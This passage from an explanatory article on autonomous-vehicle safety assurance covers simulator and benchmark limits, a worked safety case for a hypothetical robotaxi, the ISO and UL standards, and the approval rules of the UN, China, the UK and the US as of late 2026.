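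In NVIDIA's comparison, the policy could replan only every 533 milliseconds, because OmniDreams generates images in batches. A car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres in that time, so the test is poorly suited to emergency braking. The images also became less realistic over a 20-second drive. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

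More realistic images would not correct errors in simulated motion, such as those that produced impossible crashes in Prebet and colleagues' highway study. The most direct check of a simulator would be to run the same dangerous scenes in it and on a test track, with the car using its own sensors in both, and compare how often the car fails. Liu and colleagues came closest with the Lincoln, but the car received the virtual cars' positions directly rather than through its sensors.

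### What a benchmark score establishes

Researchers compare end-to-end driving systems on shared sets of simulated scenes. The scores in the table come from different tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Benchmark | Task | Result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | Plan four seconds ahead from a recorded scene | DriveSafer: catastrophic failure in 2.8% of plans |
| Fail2Drive | Drive short simulated routes with rare hazards | TFv6: 93.3% completed cleanly in familiar scenes, 70.7% in unfamiliar ones |
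| AlpaSim with NuRec | Drive for 20 seconds in a reconstructed scene | Policy built from OmniDreams: collision rate of 4.2% |

NAVSIM is not fully closed-loop, because other road users don't react to the car. A good score therefore doesn't show that a policy can recover from its own mistakes. Bench2Drive, another widely used benchmark, has traffic that reacts, but it runs in the CARLA simulator, so its results depend on how realistic CARLA is. Guan and colleagues report that policies that do well on NAVSIM tend to do well on Bench2Drive, though some rank differently on the two. They recommend testing on at least one benchmark of each kind.

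The gap between TFv6's two results on Fail2Drive shows how much a score can depend on familiar scenery. A developer who tested only the familiar routes would have had no evidence of this.

In the AlpaSim test, the policy built from OmniDreams had a lower collision rate than the 6.9 per cent of Alpamayo 1.5, a network about five times the policy's size. Both drove 574 scenes, or little more than three hours. Even if a policy had no collisions in those scenes, and the scenes were a random sample of real driving, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it collides less than about once an hour.

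## Safety cases: how approval is argued without a proof

A company that wants approval for a driverless car has to combine its simulations, track tests, road miles and any proofs into a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For example, the company might claim that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration on this city's streets, and give brake tests of ten cars on thirty streets as evidence. The argument then has to explain why those results apply to the whole fleet and the whole city.

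### A small safety case for a driverless taxi

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, on streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in any weather except snow. Its main claim is that the taxis are acceptably safe for that use. To support that claim, the engineers list the ways a taxi could hurt someone and make a claim about each.

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
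| The runtime monitor stops the taxi before any stationary obstacle reported to it in time, if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Machine-checked theorem | Proof |
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² on the city's streets | Brake tests on wet and dry roads, fleet logs | Statistics |
| The perception software misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million | Recorded encounters with known positions | Statistics |
| The taxi stops driving when snow begins | Simulation and winter trials | Statistics |
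| Remote staff answer within 20 seconds, even in a power cut | Call logs and a drill | Statistics and judgement |
| The engineers have found all the important hazards | Crash records, fleet data, expert workshops | Judgement |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Comparison with human drivers | Judgement |

The theorem is the firmest evidence in the table, but it does not help when the perception software misses someone. Suppose the fleet meets 2 million pedestrians in its path each year, and the company has tested the software on 3 million independent recorded encounters without a miss. By the formula for failure-free driving, this supports a miss rate of at most one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows two missed pedestrians a year. To lower that limit to one missed pedestrian every ten years, the company would need 60 million encounters without a miss. Not every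 miss would end in a crash, but the safety case for pedestrians can be no stronger than this evidence.

No test can establish that the list of hazards is complete. The company could write the argument in formal logic and have a computer check that the main claim follows from the others, but the argument would still depend on the judgement that a taxi can hurt people only in the listed ways.

### What the standards require

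ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (up to 3). A total of 10 puts the hazard in the strictest class, D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 put it in C, B and A. Brake failure in a driverless taxi scores 10, because it can kill, the taxi is nearly always in traffic, and nobody on board can take over. For class D, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

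ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for software in classes C and D, but a company may use other methods. The standard also requires a safety case. The first guidelines on safety arguments from MISRA, a British motor-industry body, covered only the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) reports that its working group was trying to establish what an argument for highly automated cars would need.

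A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog has no fault in this sense, because every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards and foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. If a situation is known to be hazardous, the engineers can improve the system or exclude the situation from the operational design domain.

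Unknown hazardous situations are harder to address because nobody can list them. Under ISO 21448, the company looks for them with methods likely to reveal them, such as randomised simulation and long road trials. It also sets a target in advance, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour, and uses the result to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This argument is statistical, so it has the same limits as all mileage and coverage evidence.

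UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 whose development Koopman led, covers the safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, such as maintenance, remote staff and unusual road users, along with common mistakes in arguing about them. The company must deal with each topic or explain why it doesn't apply, and an independent assessor checks the result. The standard sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate. The company chooses the level of risk and has to defend it, so following UL 4600 doesn't mean meeting any particular level.

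ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from December 2024, adapts the two ISO standards to trained components. The company has to turn a general safety goal into requirements on the network, such as a limit on how often it misses pedestrians within 40 metres. It must also show that its training and test data represent the conditions the car will drive in. Because the network will still make errors, the company also has to show how the rest of the car limits the harm.

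A company that retrains its network may have to repeat some or all of this work. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage AI instead, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such audits would suit weekly updates, but a company with a good process can still release a bad version, as Waymo's school bus failure showed.

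### How safe is safe enough

The goal of the ISO standards is the "absence of unreasonable risk", where a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. Regulators often add a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Companies more often publish comparisons with the average driver, whose crash rate is easier to measure.

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet has driven 20 million miles in one city and had 12 injury crashes. Average drivers would have had 40 over that distance, and careful, sober drivers in recent cars would have had 20. In five of the 12 crashes, a robotaxi pulled out from the kerb into a passing cyclist. Careful drivers would have had about one crash of this kind. The engineers understood the cause after the second crash and had a fix ready, but the company postponed it to avoid delaying a launch elsewhere.

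The fleet easily passes the comparison with average drivers. It also passes the comparison with careful drivers if only total crashes matter, since a fleet with their crash rate would have about a 4 per cent chance of 12 or fewer crashes. It fails if it must match a careful driver in each kind of situation. It almost certainly fails the test of unreasonable risk too, because the company knew of a danger to one group and could have removed it. With 25 crashes in total, the fleet would still have had fewer than average drivers but more than careful ones.

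Comparing a system with a careful driver situation by situation requires a precise description of that driver. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes a model driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a risk and decelerates at up to about 7.6 m/s². If another car cuts in 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres while this driver reacts and by 6.6 metres during braking, about 14 metres in total, not counting the distance lost while the braking force builds up. The model driver would avoid a crash if the car cut in 20 metres ahead, so a system that crashes in that situation has done worse. At 10 metres, the model driver would crash too.

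A model of a careful driver works for a cut-in, where a few numbers describe the whole situation, but nobody has a similar model for passing a school at closing time. Unreasonable risk can't be measured at all, but in the example it is the only one of the three criteria that the fleet's treatment of cyclists clearly fails.

### The rules in late 2026

| Rules | Evidence before release | Who checks it | Formal proof |
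|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety management system, safety case, and simulation, track and road tests | National approval authority | Not required |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Safety management system, safety documents, and the same three kinds of test | Assessors, with confirmatory tests by third-party bodies | Not required |
| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally | Secretary of State | Not required |
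| United States, federal rules | Manufacturer's own certification to general vehicle standards | No federal approval; NHTSA can act afterwards | Not required |

**United Nations.** The UN forum adopted two versions of the new rules in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including Japan and the members of the European Union. It is not yet in force. Under the 30 July notice (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to use it.

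The draft global regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). To show this, the manufacturer submits a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to ensure that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News reported that simulators must meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass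 marks.

This makes the rules flexible enough for very different designs, but two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. A guidance document is meant to reduce that risk. It will not be binding, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In working papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarised in October, the United Kingdom found requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment instructions, and Japan asked for work on end-to-end systems because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. In November, seven parties, including China and the United States, proposed a timetable for amendments that runs to January 2029, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

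China published the standard GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026. It is mandatory for cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it excludes automated parking. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

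Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a standard that requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver and to pose no unreasonable risk to anyone on the road. It lists three checks: an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its documents, and confirmatory tests by third-party organisations on closed courses, on roads and in simulation. If a car without a standby driver is failing, it may stop in a safe area, at the roadside or, depending on how severe the failure is, in its own lane.

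A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would require a qualified institution to test whether a vehicle follows traffic rules before the manufacturer could get permission to produce it. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that a separate draft standard would set out the tests, and that proposed guidance on developing and testing end-to-end systems is open for comment until 10 December 2026.

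**United Kingdom.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A statement of safety principles must supply the detail, with the aim that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that roads become safer overall. Each authorised car has a company responsible for how it drives. In 2025 the government said it intended to start the whole system in the second half of 2027.

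In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for brakes, lights and other equipment. No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives, so a robotaxi with ordinary controls needs no federal approval. States may require permits, as California does. A vehicle that doesn't meet the equipment standards, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs a federal exemption. One way to qualify is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply.

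NHTSA relies mainly on evidence gathered after release. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, follow-up on reports about these systems and driver-assistance systems had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. The reports help NHTSA find problems, but a crash count doesn't give a crash rate without the miles driven.

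In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. US law requires these to be objective, and it may be difficult to make a criterion such as "competent and careful" objective. The agency has also listed the safety case as a possible chapter of new voluntary guidance, which is open for public comment until July 2027. However, it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

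In 肖's interview, Sifakis also said that the United States relies on manufacturers' own statistics, which leaves no clear rules for how a company shows that its cars are safe. He preferred China's approach of writing rules and testing compliance, even if it slows the technology down. However, the Chinese standard does not include the coverage criterion that he considers essential.

### A case written to persuade

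The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that needs the approval. They start from the conclusion that the car is safe and look for support, so they may overlook evidence against it. A long, well-organised document can make such gaps hard to notice. In the taxi example, the company might report 3 million encounters without a miss and leave out that nearly all of them were in daylight.

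In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk. The engineers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved.

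Independent assessment is the usual safeguard. UL 4600 requires it, and the UN, Chinese and British systems all give an outside authority the final decision. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, which approved the work without examining it properly. An assessor needs the time, expertise and raw data to test the argument, and the authority to refuse approval. Chinese test bodies can at least run their own tests. The British Act makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

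Companies can also attach a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, to each claim and decide in advance what result would contradict it. The taxi company claims that its software misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million. It can search fleet recordings for pedestrians the car detected much later than it should have. If the true rate were one in a million, the company would expect two misses in 2 million encounters, and the chance of six or more would be less than 2 per cent. If it finds six, it has to withdraw the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

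Choosing good indicators is difficult. The European Commission tested several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 study. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, the crash was ranked as more dangerous 88 per cent of the time using the distance to the vehicle ahead, and 83 per cent using the time left before a collision, according to figures in GlobalAutoRegs. These results come from human drivers and show only that the indicators can be used to recognise a crash, which is easier than warning of one in time to change the software.

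Monitoring after release tests claims that no one thought to measure beforehand. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report significant safety events, and the British Act requires the government to monitor how authorised cars perform. This evidence is the hardest for a company to shape in its favour, provided outsiders can see both the incidents and the miles driven. It arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk, so it can correct a misleading safety case but cannot justify the original approval.
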